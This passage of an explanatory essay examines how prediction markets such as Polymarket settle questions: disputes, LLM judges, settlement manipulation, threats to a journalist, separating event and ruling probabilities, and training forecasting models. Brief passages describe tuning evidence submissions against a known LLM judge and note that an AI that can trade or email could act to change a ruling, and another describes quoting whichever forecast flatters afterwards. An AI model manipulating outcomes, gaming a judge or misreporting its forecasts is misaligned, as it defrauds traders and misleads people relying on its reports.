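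Some of the markets may also have been easy. Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical history. On Polymarket a first dispute only starts a new round, so a market with that history settled without a token-holder vote. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer too early. Many such questions are no longer contentious once the deadline has passed. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 259 markets ended as No. If 75% did, a program that always answered No would have scored higher than GPT-4o Search Preview.

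Agreement with a ruling also doesn't make the ruling right. In the suit market, a model that followed the newspapers and answered Yes would have lost a point. That scoring is correct if the goal is to predict rulings, but it is a problem for Wen and colleagues, who suggest that models could make arbitration more objective, because a model that reproduced every mistake the voters made would have scored 100%.

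### When the resolver is itself a language model

Researchers have proposed having language models settle markets. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes a market in which traders can submit the evidence that settles it and a language model acts as judge. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) uses UMA's two stages, cheap automatic acceptance and expensive human arbitration, as the pattern for escalating hard cases from AI resolvers.

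If a platform announces which model it will use and with what prompt, a forecaster can rehearse the ruling. The forecaster lists the ways the event could turn out, writes the evidence that each would produce, and runs the model on each version several times. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and vᵢ the share of runs in which the model answers Yes, then

q = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Suppose a forecaster had done this for the suit question, giving a 60% chance that Zelenskyy would wear military dress, 10% an ordinary business suit and 30% something in between. The model always returns No for the first and Yes for the second, and it returns Yes in 14 of 20 runs for the third. Then q = 0 + 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.70, or 31%. With 20 runs, the standard error on the borderline case is about ten percentage points, which changes the forecast by only three.

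No committee would rule on the same hypothetical case twenty times, but a model can, and with some models a forecaster would need fewer runs. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of the disputed markets, so one run would usually have revealed its answer to a given set of evidence. In the same table, GPT-4o Search Preview was more consistent than GPT-4o but agreed with the final answers less often. Consistency is what matters for predicting a model's ruling, because a forecaster can learn a consistent misreading as easily as a correct one.

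The rehearsal fails if the platform changes the model or the prompt, if the real evidence differs from the imagined evidence, or if a person takes over the hard cases. Anyone can run the rehearsal, so in a market where traders supply the evidence, someone holding Yes contracts could test twenty versions of a submission on the judge and send the most persuasive one.

Some researchers use prediction markets to avoid this kind of judge. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores AI systems on Polymarket questions and says their resolution is "independent of any judge, curator, or evaluator." The resolution doesn't depend on the researchers' judgment, but when a question is disputed, UMA voters judge it.

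### Changing the answer instead of predicting it

The main danger of rewarding people for matching the ruling is that they can also profit by influencing it. Suppose a trader holds N contracts that pay a dollar each, and an action costing C would raise the chance of a favorable ruling from u to w. The action pays if

N(w − u) > C.

Scores create a similar temptation even when no money is at stake. If a forecaster gives Yes a probability of r, changing the recorded outcome from No to Yes improves the Brier score by r² − (1 − r)², or 2r − 1, which is 0.8 for a forecast of 90%. An AI system that only reports probabilities can't act on this temptation, but one that can also trade or send email can.

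The most detailed evidence comes from bets on the price of Bitcoin. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin up-down contract. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled it on a single closing price, which the data service Chainlink calculated from prices on many exchanges. A trader who held Up contracts could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds, push the price above the threshold and win the bet.

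After Polymarket launched the contract on 12 February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract was close to even odds, which is when a small push is most likely to change the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the last-second price movement reversed within ten seconds. A price change caused by real news would be more likely to last.

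Dai and colleagues then classed the tenth of windows with the largest last-second imbalances (1,613 of 16,073) as manipulated. When traders had given one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close and the late orders went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Over eight weeks, 821 wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

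Those figures are weaker evidence of intent than they look. A big late order moves the price whatever its purpose, so the 34% shows that such orders changed results but not why traders placed them. Dai and colleagues also selected the 821 wallets partly because each had made at least $2,000 in the manipulated windows, which guarantees that the group did well there. But they have a good argument against the most innocent explanation, that dealers were hedging. When one side is almost certain to win, a small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value, so a dealer has almost nothing to hedge.

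A rule change provided a better test. From 14 August, Polymarket settled the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the final ten seconds moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The extra imbalance fell from 30% in the 79 days before the change to 13% in the 79 days after, and it was no longer concentrated in close contests. Late pushes against the favored side now succeeded no more often than that side lost in normal windows. The new rule would have given people who were reacting to news or hedging much less reason to stop trading late.

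Before the switch, every recorded answer could be correct under the written rules even when someone had manipulated the price. A forecaster who studied only Bitcoin's usual movements would still have been too confident in the favored side. Even forecasters who would never manipulate a price had a strong reason to consider more than the event itself, because other traders might manipulate it.

When a question depends on news reports, traders may pressure a reporter to influence how it resolves. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported it in a short item. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted, so a Yes depended on whether a warhead or only debris had landed. Fabian describes what followed in *Gamblers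 trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (2026).

Several strangers wrote to Fabian asking him to change the report to say that Israel had intercepted the missile. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. A journalist he knew passed on the same request from an acquaintance. The acquaintance turned out to have bet on Polymarket and to have offered the journalist part of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Then a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian death threats and wrote that if he made "us" lose $900,000, they would spend at least as much to "finish" him.

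Fabian went to the police and left the report unchanged, though he told The Washington Post that he had considered revising it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The money at stake helps explain why anyone tried to influence the ruling. To someone with $900,000 at risk, raising the chance of a favorable ruling by two percentage points is worth at least $18,000, before counting the risk of prison. The forged email might also have worked without Fabian's help if the people settling the market had believed it.

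A trader can also try to control the vote. Liu and colleagues point out that where a vote is final, the winning side defines the correct answer, so nothing can correct a corrupted vote. For security, they say, the stake needed to control a vote should be at least as large as the possible gain from a wrong ruling. UMA relies partly on a looser deterrent, the expectation that a corrupt ruling would reduce the value of the voters' own tokens. The Defiant notes that all UMA tokens were worth $95 million when the suit market's volume was $242 million. That comparison exaggerates the danger, because volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands, while the gain from a false ruling depends on the contracts outstanding at the end.

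Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer could confiscate the stakes of those who voted wrongly and use them to compensate traders. In simulations with past Polymarket and UMA data, rewards of about $120 or less attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets the system accepted, under baseline assumptions about the cost of checking evidence. Appeals would give traders less to gain from buying votes, but anyone forecasting a disputed answer would also have to predict the reviewer's decision.

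## The case for giving both probabilities

A tournament entry allows only one number, so the forecaster has to choose what it refers to. An AI system that answers a person in sentences can give both the chance that the event happens and the chance that the resolver records a Yes. It can also name the clause that makes the two differ and put the figure the person needs first.

Suppose a market asks whether two governments will sign a trade agreement by 31 December, and the rules also require them to publish the signed text by then. A good answer might give about a 36% chance that they sign in time and a 30% chance that the market resolves Yes, and explain that the difference is mostly due to the risk of late publication. A reader who knows that these governments always publish on the day of signing can correct the second figure. If the platform drops the publication rule, only the second figure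 changes. A reader given only the 30% couldn't make either adjustment.

Some AI systems already divide the work this way. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) includes the prompts for a team of AI agents that analyse Polymarket. A "catalyst" agent deals mostly with the event, looking for news and data that would move a probability. A "resolution-risk" agent examines wording, deadlines, official sources and the risk of an unexpected settlement, which mostly concern the ruling.

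### Recovering the event's probability from a price

The 30% in this example is the market's price. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that on markets where token holders settle disputes, casual readers can't tell how much of the price comes from the event's probability and how much from expectations about the ruling. To separate the two, a forecaster has to estimate how often the record shows an event that didn't happen and how often it misses one that did.

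Say the market records a Yes for 80% of agreements signed in time, and for 2% of cases in which nobody signs, perhaps because the resolver accepts an agreement in principle. Rearranging the identity q = s·p + f·(1 − p) gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f) = (0.30 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 0.36.

In about 359 of 1,000 such cases, the governments would sign. The market would resolve Yes in 287 of those and in 13 of the other 641, for a total of 300.

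The 80% is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it:

| Share of signed agreements recorded as Yes | Implied chance of signing |
|---|---|
| 60% | 48% |
| 70% | 41% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 90% | 32% |
| 100% | 29% |

Lowering the share by 20 points adds 12 points to the estimate, but raising it by 20 removes only 7. When the share is about 95%, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the price equals the chance of signing.

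If a forecaster thinks 60% and 100% are equally likely, the right estimate depends on what the traders know. Traders who are just as unsure will have priced the contract using the average, 80%, so the estimate stays at 36%. If the traders know how the resolver treats late texts but the forecaster doesn't, the chance of signing is either 48% or 29%, which averages 38% if the forecaster can't tell from the price which is right. The forecaster should then report the range as well as the average.

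The formula sometimes shows that its inputs are wrong. A price of 85% would imply a 106% chance of signing, so the traders must think the market records more than 80% of signed agreements. The false-Yes rate matters most at low prices. A price of 3% implies a 2.5% chance of signing if the false-Yes rate is 1%, and no chance if it is 3%. The price may also be a poor estimate of the chance of a recorded Yes, for instance if traders habitually overpay for long shots.

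Average error rates don't help much once something has happened that the rules don't clearly cover. One Polymarket contract was on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that traders agreed a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet didn't count, and the price fell almost to zero. UMA then ruled Yes. Nobody could have inferred the chance of US forces entering Iran from that price, because traders already knew about the rescue and were forecasting how UMA would classify it.

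A statistical test of trading skill classifies the people who bought No in that market as unskilled losers. The paper calls this misleading, since they were responding to public information about an ambiguous rule. According to the paper, no known diagnostic separates forecasting an event from forecasting how someone will interpret the criteria, and the separation may not even be meaningful. Trading records alone may never show the difference, but a forecaster could have shown it in advance by writing down 2% for a ground invasion and 25% for a recorded Yes, with a note that the rules didn't mention rescues.

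### Four people with the same question

| Who is asking | Figure to put first | Use of the other figure |
|---|---|---|
| A tournament | Recorded Yes | A remark in the written reasoning, if there is room |
| A trader | Recorded Yes, estimated independently of the price | Working out which news would move the price |
| An importer making plans | The event | Checking whether the contract would work as insurance |
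| Someone who pastes the question without saying why | Whichever the clues favour | Covering a wrong guess |

The tournament scores the recorded answer, so the AI should enter 30%. Entering 36% would worsen its Brier score by only about 0.004 on average, but there is no reason to do so.

An AI that gets its figures from the market price is useless to a trader. If it works back from the price to the chance of the event, then uses the same error rates to calculate the chance of a Yes ruling, it just returns 30%. The AI has to bring in other evidence. Suppose it agrees that the chance of signing is 36% but has found that these governments publish quickly, so the market would record 90% of signed agreements. A Yes contract is then worth about 34 cents, and buying at 30 earns about four cents on average, all of it from knowing how quickly the governments publish. A trader may also care about what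 happens after the ruling. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part II* (2026) distinguishes the oracle's final result, the payout rule that the protocol records and the cash in a holder's account.

The importer holds stock that would lose value if the agreement cut tariffs, and will sell now if the chance of an agreement is above one third. The importer would therefore sell based on the event probability of 36%, but wait based on the market price of 30%. If the importer instead keeps the stock and buys Yes contracts as insurance, the 30% figure matters too, because the insurance fails if the governments sign and the market records No. There is a 7% chance of this, which is about one in five of the cases where the governments sign.

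With a pasted question, the AI has to rely on clues to tell which probability the person wants. Mentioning a position or a contest suggests that they want the probability of the recorded answer. Using their own words or describing their plans suggests that they want the probability of the event. If they pasted only the full criteria, the probability of a recorded Yes should probably come first, since they took the trouble to include the rules, and the probability of the event can follow in the next sentence.

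### When to ask and when to go on

An AI that gives both probabilities usually doesn't need to ask which one the person wants. If it puts the wrong one first, the reader loses a few seconds. It should therefore state how it interpreted the question and answer without asking when the answer has room for both probabilities, or when they round to the same number. It also has to answer without asking when nobody is there to reply, as with a bot in a tournament.

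It should ask before doing something that depends on the reading and is hard to undo, such as selling the importer's stock. Asking is also worthwhile if each reading would require hours of different research.

OpenAI's older guidance for its models, since replaced, supports both habits. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions were sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent. Its example was an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

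### What Anthropic and OpenAI now tell their models

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026), tells its Claude models to look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want and to take requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, so offering just one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

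The constitution also separates an immediate request from the goal behind it. A person who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them.

These passages cover requests in general, with examples from writing and programming, so applying them to forecasts is an inference. But the bug example fits forecasts well. A person who asks for the chance that a market resolves Yes should get that number, plus a mention that the event itself is more likely. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that build on it, so if a company running a forecasting bot wants only a forecast of the recorded answer, Claude should give only that.

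OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions while remaining faithful to human intent. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) writes that this faithfulness is the foundation of the document's five values.

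In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the spec discusses at length the need to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should address each plausible meaning where possible. It should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. Mowshowitz quotes a passage criticising both models that follow instructions only literally and any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

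Covering all bases is the closest either company's guidance comes to recommending two figures, though here too, applying it to forecasting is an inference. If an AI was asked about the market and silently replaced 30% with 36% because it judged the event more important, it would be making the kind of private decision that OpenAI warns against, even if the importer was better off with the 36%.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Askell and colleagues say much the same about Claude. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is a pasted question with room for only one number in the reply.

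### Checking the event figure

Platforms store only the recorded answer, so a forecast of the event itself may never be scored. Scores on the recorded answer don't show how accurate that forecast was. One forecaster might give the governments a 36% chance of signing an agreement, and the market an 80% chance of recording Yes if they sign. Another might put these figures at 60% and 49%. If both assume a 2% chance of a recorded Yes without a signing, both would forecast a 30% chance of a recorded Yes and get identical scores, however many such questions they answered.

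Someone could still score the event probability separately, though, by writing down at the start what counts as the event and checking some months after the deadline whether it had happened in time. This would have worked for the Strategy market, where the company's filing showed that it had sold bitcoin in time even though the recorded answer was No. It works badly for the AGI questions, because people disagree about what the event is. For those questions, an AI can at least say which event its probability refers to, and readers can judge that probability by the same system's accuracy on events that can be checked.

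### Choosing the flattering number afterwards

A forecaster with two probabilities can later quote whichever one looks better. Suppose it gives a 60% chance of the event and a 30% chance of a recorded Yes, and the 60% is accurate. If it quotes 60% whenever the event happens and 30% whenever it doesn't, its average Brier score on the event appears to improve from 0.24 to 0.13, even though it knows nothing more.

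A forecaster who gives one unlabelled probability can claim afterwards that it was for the real-world event rather than the resolution wording, or the reverse. Giving both probabilities, labelled beforehand and each scored only against its own outcome, makes this harder.

Labels also prevent a more innocent mistake, because the two kinds of probability can add up differently. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a Polymarket market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market could mark only one outcome as true. The players' chances of winning a title could therefore add up to more than 100%, but their chances of being marked as the winner in the market could not.

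### Questions that need only one

Most questions don't need a second probability. If a market resolves Yes for 99% of real events and 0.5% of non-events, a price of 30% implies an event probability that also rounds to 30%. An AI that added the second number every time would clutter its answers, and readers would learn to skip that number. It can check the resolution wording each time and mention the difference only if it might change what the person does.

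Unlikely events are an exception. With the same error rates, a price of 1% implies an event probability of about 0.5%, so someone who relied on the price would be willing to pay about twice as much for disaster insurance as they should.

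## How often wording decides the answer, and by how much it moves a forecast

Nobody has directly measured how often a question's recorded answer differs from what actually happened in the event people cared about, because someone would have to check the outcome independently for thousands of questions. Researchers have mostly counted formal disputes instead, or compared prices for the same event on different platforms.

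### How often traders dispute an answer

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, examined 802,863 settled Polymarket markets that opened between January 2023 and May 2026. Traders challenged the proposed answer in 1,634 (0.31%) of the 529,408 markets for which Polymarket's data include a log of challenges. Other estimates of the share of Polymarket markets challenged range from 0.2% to 1%.

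| Count | Period | Disputes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | To November 2025 | 1,604 | 159,447 proposals | 1.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | To October 2025 | 558 | 140,582 listed markets | 0.40% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro | Markets opened January 2023 to May 2026 | 1,634 | 529,408 markets | 0.31% |
| *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* | To 1 September 2026 | 4,334 | 2,123,464 proposals | 0.20% |

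Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from Polymarket's growth. Subtracting the earlier dataset from the later one leaves about 1.96 million later proposals and 2,730 disputes, a rate of 0.14%. The rate is approximate because the two datasets don't cover exactly the same contracts. Almost three quarters of the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample opened in 2026, when Polymarket was listing huge numbers of near-identical short contracts, such as whether a cryptocurrency would rise in the next 15 minutes. The low recent rate is therefore a poor starting point for a forecaster with a single hand-written question about a peace deal.

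The figures in the first two rows differ by a factor of 2.5, although they cover almost the same period. Wen and colleagues probably missed some disputes, because they relied on a status field in Polymarket's data, and Mahrous and Di Pietro found no dispute log for about a third of markets, mostly older ones.

Disputed markets are also much larger than average. They account for 5.8% of trading volume in Mahrous and Di Pietro's full sample and 8.6% among the markets with logs. The second figure implies that the average disputed market had about 30 times the volume of the average undisputed one. This is partly because traders are more likely to challenge an answer when more money depends on it, and partly because disputes attract trading, as in the market on Zelenskyy's suit. The 5.8% therefore overstates how much money depended on the wording before the arguments began.

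### Which contracts traders dispute

Mahrous and Di Pietro found large differences according to where a market gets its answer.

| Source of the answer | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed on the blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| The market's description alone | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
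| Entertainment reference, such as a box-office tracker | 475 | 3.79% |

The highest and lowest rates are uncertain because the highest is based on only 18 disputes and the lowest on about three. Overall, though, traders challenge answers less often when the source reports a number than when somebody has to interpret media coverage. The dispute rate is 1.64% for markets on whether a public figure or news outlet will mention a certain word.

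These raw rates don't show whether the source matters or whether markets with vague sources cover more contentious subjects. To study other features of the text, Mahrous and Di Pietro borrowed a method that epidemiologists use for rare diseases. They matched each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, opened in the same quarter and used the same type of source. They then tested which features of the text set the disputed markets apart from their 6,520 matches.

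Reading difficulty had the most stable effect. Mahrous and Di Pietro measured it with the Flesch–Kincaid score, which converts sentence and word length into an American school grade. Each extra grade was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% interval 14% to 34%). If that effect compounds, rules written five grades above average would raise the chance of a dispute from 0.31% to about 0.87%.

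Markets with at least one edge-case clause, covering things like postponements, ties or an unavailable source, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. But among markets with such clauses, those that covered more contingencies had lower odds. The researchers' explanation is that question writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. If so, the clause is a sign of a risky question, and deleting it would not make the question safer.

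Because the matching holds the type of source constant, Mahrous and Di Pietro estimated the effect of source type in separate models. The odds of a dispute were about five times as high with no identifiable source as with a mechanical feed. Compared with no identifiable source, a freely accessible source was associated with 44% lower odds of a dispute, and a paywalled or otherwise restricted source with 82% lower odds. Restricted sources may just be more reliable, but fewer traders can check them, so some wrong answers may go unchallenged.

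All these results are associations. Market writers choose the subject, the length of the rules and the clauses together, and two markets on the same topic can still be about very different events. Rules for a ceasefire need longer sentences than rules for an election winner, and people would argue more about the ceasefire even if its rules were written simply. The matching also doesn't equalise trading volume, and the researchers found that harder text and more edge-case clauses go with higher volume, so part of the 23% may reflect the money at stake. To find out whether plainer wording prevents disputes, a platform would have to vary the wording of similar contracts at random. A forecaster can still use the association to judge which questions are risky without knowing whether the wording causes the disputes.

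### Predicting a dispute from the text

Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, along with twelve examples, and asked them to predict which markets traders would dispute. Traders had disputed half of them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 57% of the markets correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It flagged 34% of the disputed markets and about 20% of the others. GPT-4o classified 40% correctly.

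Mahrous and Di Pietro trained a statistical model on information available when each market opened. It reached an AUC of 0.78, which means it would give a randomly chosen disputed market a higher risk score than a randomly chosen undisputed one 78% of the time. But most of the markets it flagged would not be disputed. Out of 100,000 markets with 310 disputes, reviewers who read the riskiest 5% would read 5,000 markets and find 85 disputes. That is 27.4% of all the disputes, but only about 1.7% of the markets they read.

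The two results look further apart than they are, because Wen and colleagues tested on a half-and-half sample and Mahrous and Di Pietro used the real rate of one in 320. We can put them on the same scale:

| | Accuracy if half the markets are disputed | Share of flagged markets disputed at the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 0.5% |
| Mahrous and Di Pietro's model, flagging the riskiest 5% | 61% | 1.7% |

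A lower threshold would raise the trained model's accuracy on a balanced sample, perhaps to about 70%. The model still has an advantage over the language models, probably because it learned from more than a thousand disputes and they saw only nine. It also uses the topic and the type of source, so it can predict disputes without detecting any ambiguity in the text, for example by learning that traders dispute markets about what politicians say more often than markets about tennis. The AUC of 0.78 therefore doesn't measure how much of the risk comes from wording.

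Newer language models might do better than those Wen and colleagues tested, but they can't predict every dispute from the text alone. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes arise mainly from later developments, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation. For example, the gap in the Strategy contract mattered only because the company disclosed its sale late.

Even a good warning changes an early forecast very little, because a 1.7% chance of a dispute can shift the probability of a recorded Yes by at most 1.7 percentage points. The chance that the wording doesn't cover what happens limits the shift in the same way.

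### What a count of disputes gets wrong

Many disputes have little to do with wording. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 decisions by UMA voters and found that 54% were that it was too early to settle the question, 25% were Yes, 19% No and 2% "unknown". Removing the same share from Mahrous and Di Pietro's 0.31% leaves about 0.14% of markets, or one in 700. This adjustment is crude because many first disputes never reach a vote, and a ruling of "too early" can itself involve wording. For instance, whether it was too early to settle the mineral-deal market depended on what counted as a deal.

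Traders also dispute contracts that leave almost nothing to interpret. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's data, the dispute rate for 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts was 0.40%, above the average for all markets, even though resolving them only requires comparing two prices. Some challenges are probably gambles. Someone who stands to lose $100,000 can rationally risk a $750 bond on a baseless challenge if it has even a 1% chance of success.

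But a count of disputes also leaves out many cases where the wording mattered. When a clear rule doesn't match the real-world event, as in the missile contract that required the Pentagon's confirmation, traders have no good grounds to dispute the outcome. The same is true when someone manipulates the price of Bitcoin just before a contract closes. Problems in small markets may also go undisputed, because a trader with $50 at stake has little reason to post a $750 bond and spend days arguing. Half the markets in Mahrous and Di Pietro's sample had less than about $3,500 in total trading.

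Other problems end before a dispute begins. Nechepurenko counted almost as many clarifications as disputes. On one of Polymarket's settlement systems, 615 questions had their text updated and then settled without the reset that normally follows a dispute. Some platforms can also cancel, or annul, a question. Annulment rates are about 8% on Metaculus and 4% for machine-written questions, many times Polymarket's dispute rate, but they include questions with faults other than ambiguous wording.

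A better test is to establish independently what happened and compare it with the ruling. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, came close to doing this for another purpose. They had an AI agent search the web for the first report of each of 256 geopolitical events, such as military strikes, that satisfied the rules of the relevant Polymarket market. For the 208 events they kept, the dates of those reports gave the same answer as Polymarket's ruling in 98% of the related markets.

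Some of the remaining 2% may be the agent's mistakes. But Fan and colleagues had already dropped events whose dates conflicted with the market, and they chose events that a single report could settle. They also started from markets that had resolved Yes, so they would have missed events that produced only a No. The true rate of mismatch for geopolitical questions in general is probably higher than 2%. Because they looked for reports that satisfied the written rules, the comparison also doesn't measure how often those rules didn't match the question's intent.

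The difference between 0.14% and 2% matters for scores. Suppose a forecaster always gives 95% to the answer that the rules support. A ruling the other way raises the squared error from 0.0025 to 0.9025. If this happens in 0.14% of questions, the average Brier score worsens by about 0.001, which is negligible. At 2%, it worsens by 0.018, or a sixth of the Metaculus crowd's average score in 2021. But a forecaster could avoid much of that loss only by knowing which rulings would go the other way.

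### The same event at two prices

Price differences between platforms could reveal wording problems that never lead to a dispute. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, used language models to look for matching contracts among 102,275 events on ten platforms, up to August 2025. About 6% of the events had a counterpart on another platform that meant the same thing or was logically related, for example because one outcome implied the other. Even for the most heavily traded matches, prices typically stayed 2 to 4% away from the level at which trading on the difference would no longer be profitable after costs.

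Wording probably explains little of that typical gap. Gebele and Matthes checked the contracts they had labelled equivalent against the stated criteria, and against the outcomes where available, and found only one exception. They attribute the gaps mainly to the cost of exploiting them. A trader who buys Yes on one platform and No on the other can't cancel the positions against each other, and has to leave the money in both until they settle.

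Their check can't rule out every difference in wording. Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Two Models of Event Finality* that two contracts can settle the same way and still have different rules for things that didn't happen, such as a postponement or a corrected result. Cardi B's performance was one of the rare events that exposed such a difference between Kalshi and Polymarket.

Prices can also be inconsistent within one platform, where differences between platforms' rules can't be the cause. *Price as Focal Point* cites a finding that on 62 of the 65 days before the 2024 US presidential election, the prices of the Trump and Harris contracts on at least one major platform didn't add up to a dollar.

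The same election shows how to estimate the effect of wording. Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory depended on news networks calling the race for him, and Kalshi's depended on his inauguration. Before election night, the gap between the two prices averaged about 3 cents and sometimes reached 7. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the networks would call the race for Trump and, if they did, a 1% chance that he would not be inaugurated. The Kalshi contract would then be worth half a cent less than Polymarket's.

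Kalshi's rule also made traders wait about eleven weeks longer for their money. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates that Polymarket traders require a return of roughly 3 to 7% a year for tying up money in a nearly certain bet. For months, a bet that Jesus Christ would not return in 2025 cost about 96 cents, although few traders can have believed there was a 4% chance that he would. At those rates, an eleven-week delay takes 0.3 to 0.7 cents off a 50-cent contract. The effect was probably smaller on Kalshi, which pays interest on traders' balances.

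Under these assumptions, the different rules explain about one cent of the three-cent gap, including the effect of the delay. They explain it only if Kalshi's price was the lower one, because both effects reduce the value of its contract.

Gebele and Matthes found one exception among their equivalent pairs, two contracts on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often records a different temperature. Both the human checker and the language models had misclassified the pair as equivalent. Neither rule is ambiguous, so a trader who overlooked the station would have no grounds for a dispute.

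The choice of weather station affects a forecast more when the expected temperature is close to the threshold. Suppose both contracts resolve Yes if the high exceeds 80°F, and the forecast is 81°F for Central Park and 79°F for LaGuardia, each with a standard error of two degrees. The chance of a Yes is then about 69% on Kalshi and 31% on Polymarket. Someone who used a single forecast of 80°F for the whole city would say 50% and be 19 points off on both platforms. If the forecasts were 91°F and 89°F, Yes would be almost certain at either station, and the same mistake would make almost no difference.

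## What training on settled questions teaches a forecaster

Developers can train a language model to forecast by rewarding it on thousands of questions whose answers they already have. The reward depends on the recorded answer, so the model learns the resolver's mistakes and habits along with the patterns of real events.

### One training step

1. A developer picks a question that settled after the model's general training data ended, and chooses a forecast date before the answer was known.
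2. The model receives the question and news published before that date.
3. It writes out some reasoning and gives a probability. It does this several times, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random.
4. A program scores each probability against the recorded answer.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that reasoning like that in the better attempts becomes more likely.

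Suppose four attempts at a question give 10%, 20%, 30% and 60%. If the question is recorded as Yes, their average Brier score is 0.525, and training favours the attempts at 30% and 60%, which beat that average. If it is recorded as No, the average is 0.125, and training favours the attempts at 10%, 20% and 30%. One question teaches very little, but over many similar questions the adjustments balance out when the forecast equals the share of questions recorded as Yes.

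A popular training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), upsets this balance because it divides the difference between each attempt's score and the average by the spread of the scores. Attempts near 10% get similar scores when the record is No and more varied scores when it is Yes, so the division shrinks the effect of the rare Yes. A formula in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) implies that for an event with a 10% chance, training would push attempts clustered around 10% towards about 1%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of overconfidence in practice. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it.

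### Three forecasters and their answer keys

None of the three systems below includes the division. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind Lightning Rod Labs' Foresight-32B. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenForecaster, a much smaller model that answers questions such as who will become prime minister.

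| | Mantic | Foresight-32B | OpenForecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | About 10,000 on whether an event would happen by a date | 5,120 yes-or-no questions | About 52,000 open-ended questions, plus 2,000 from Metaculus |
| What the model sees | The question and a research summary | A description of the event and earlier news | Question, background, criteria and up to five news excerpts |
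| Source of the answers | An automated pipeline | Another AI model reading later news | The news article behind each question |
| Reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Accuracy plus a version of the Brier score |

Mantic's model made eight attempts at each question. Its average score on a 2025 Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. But a forecaster who answered every question with 18.8%, the share of Yeses in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, so a good part of any such score comes from the fact that most events people ask about don't happen.

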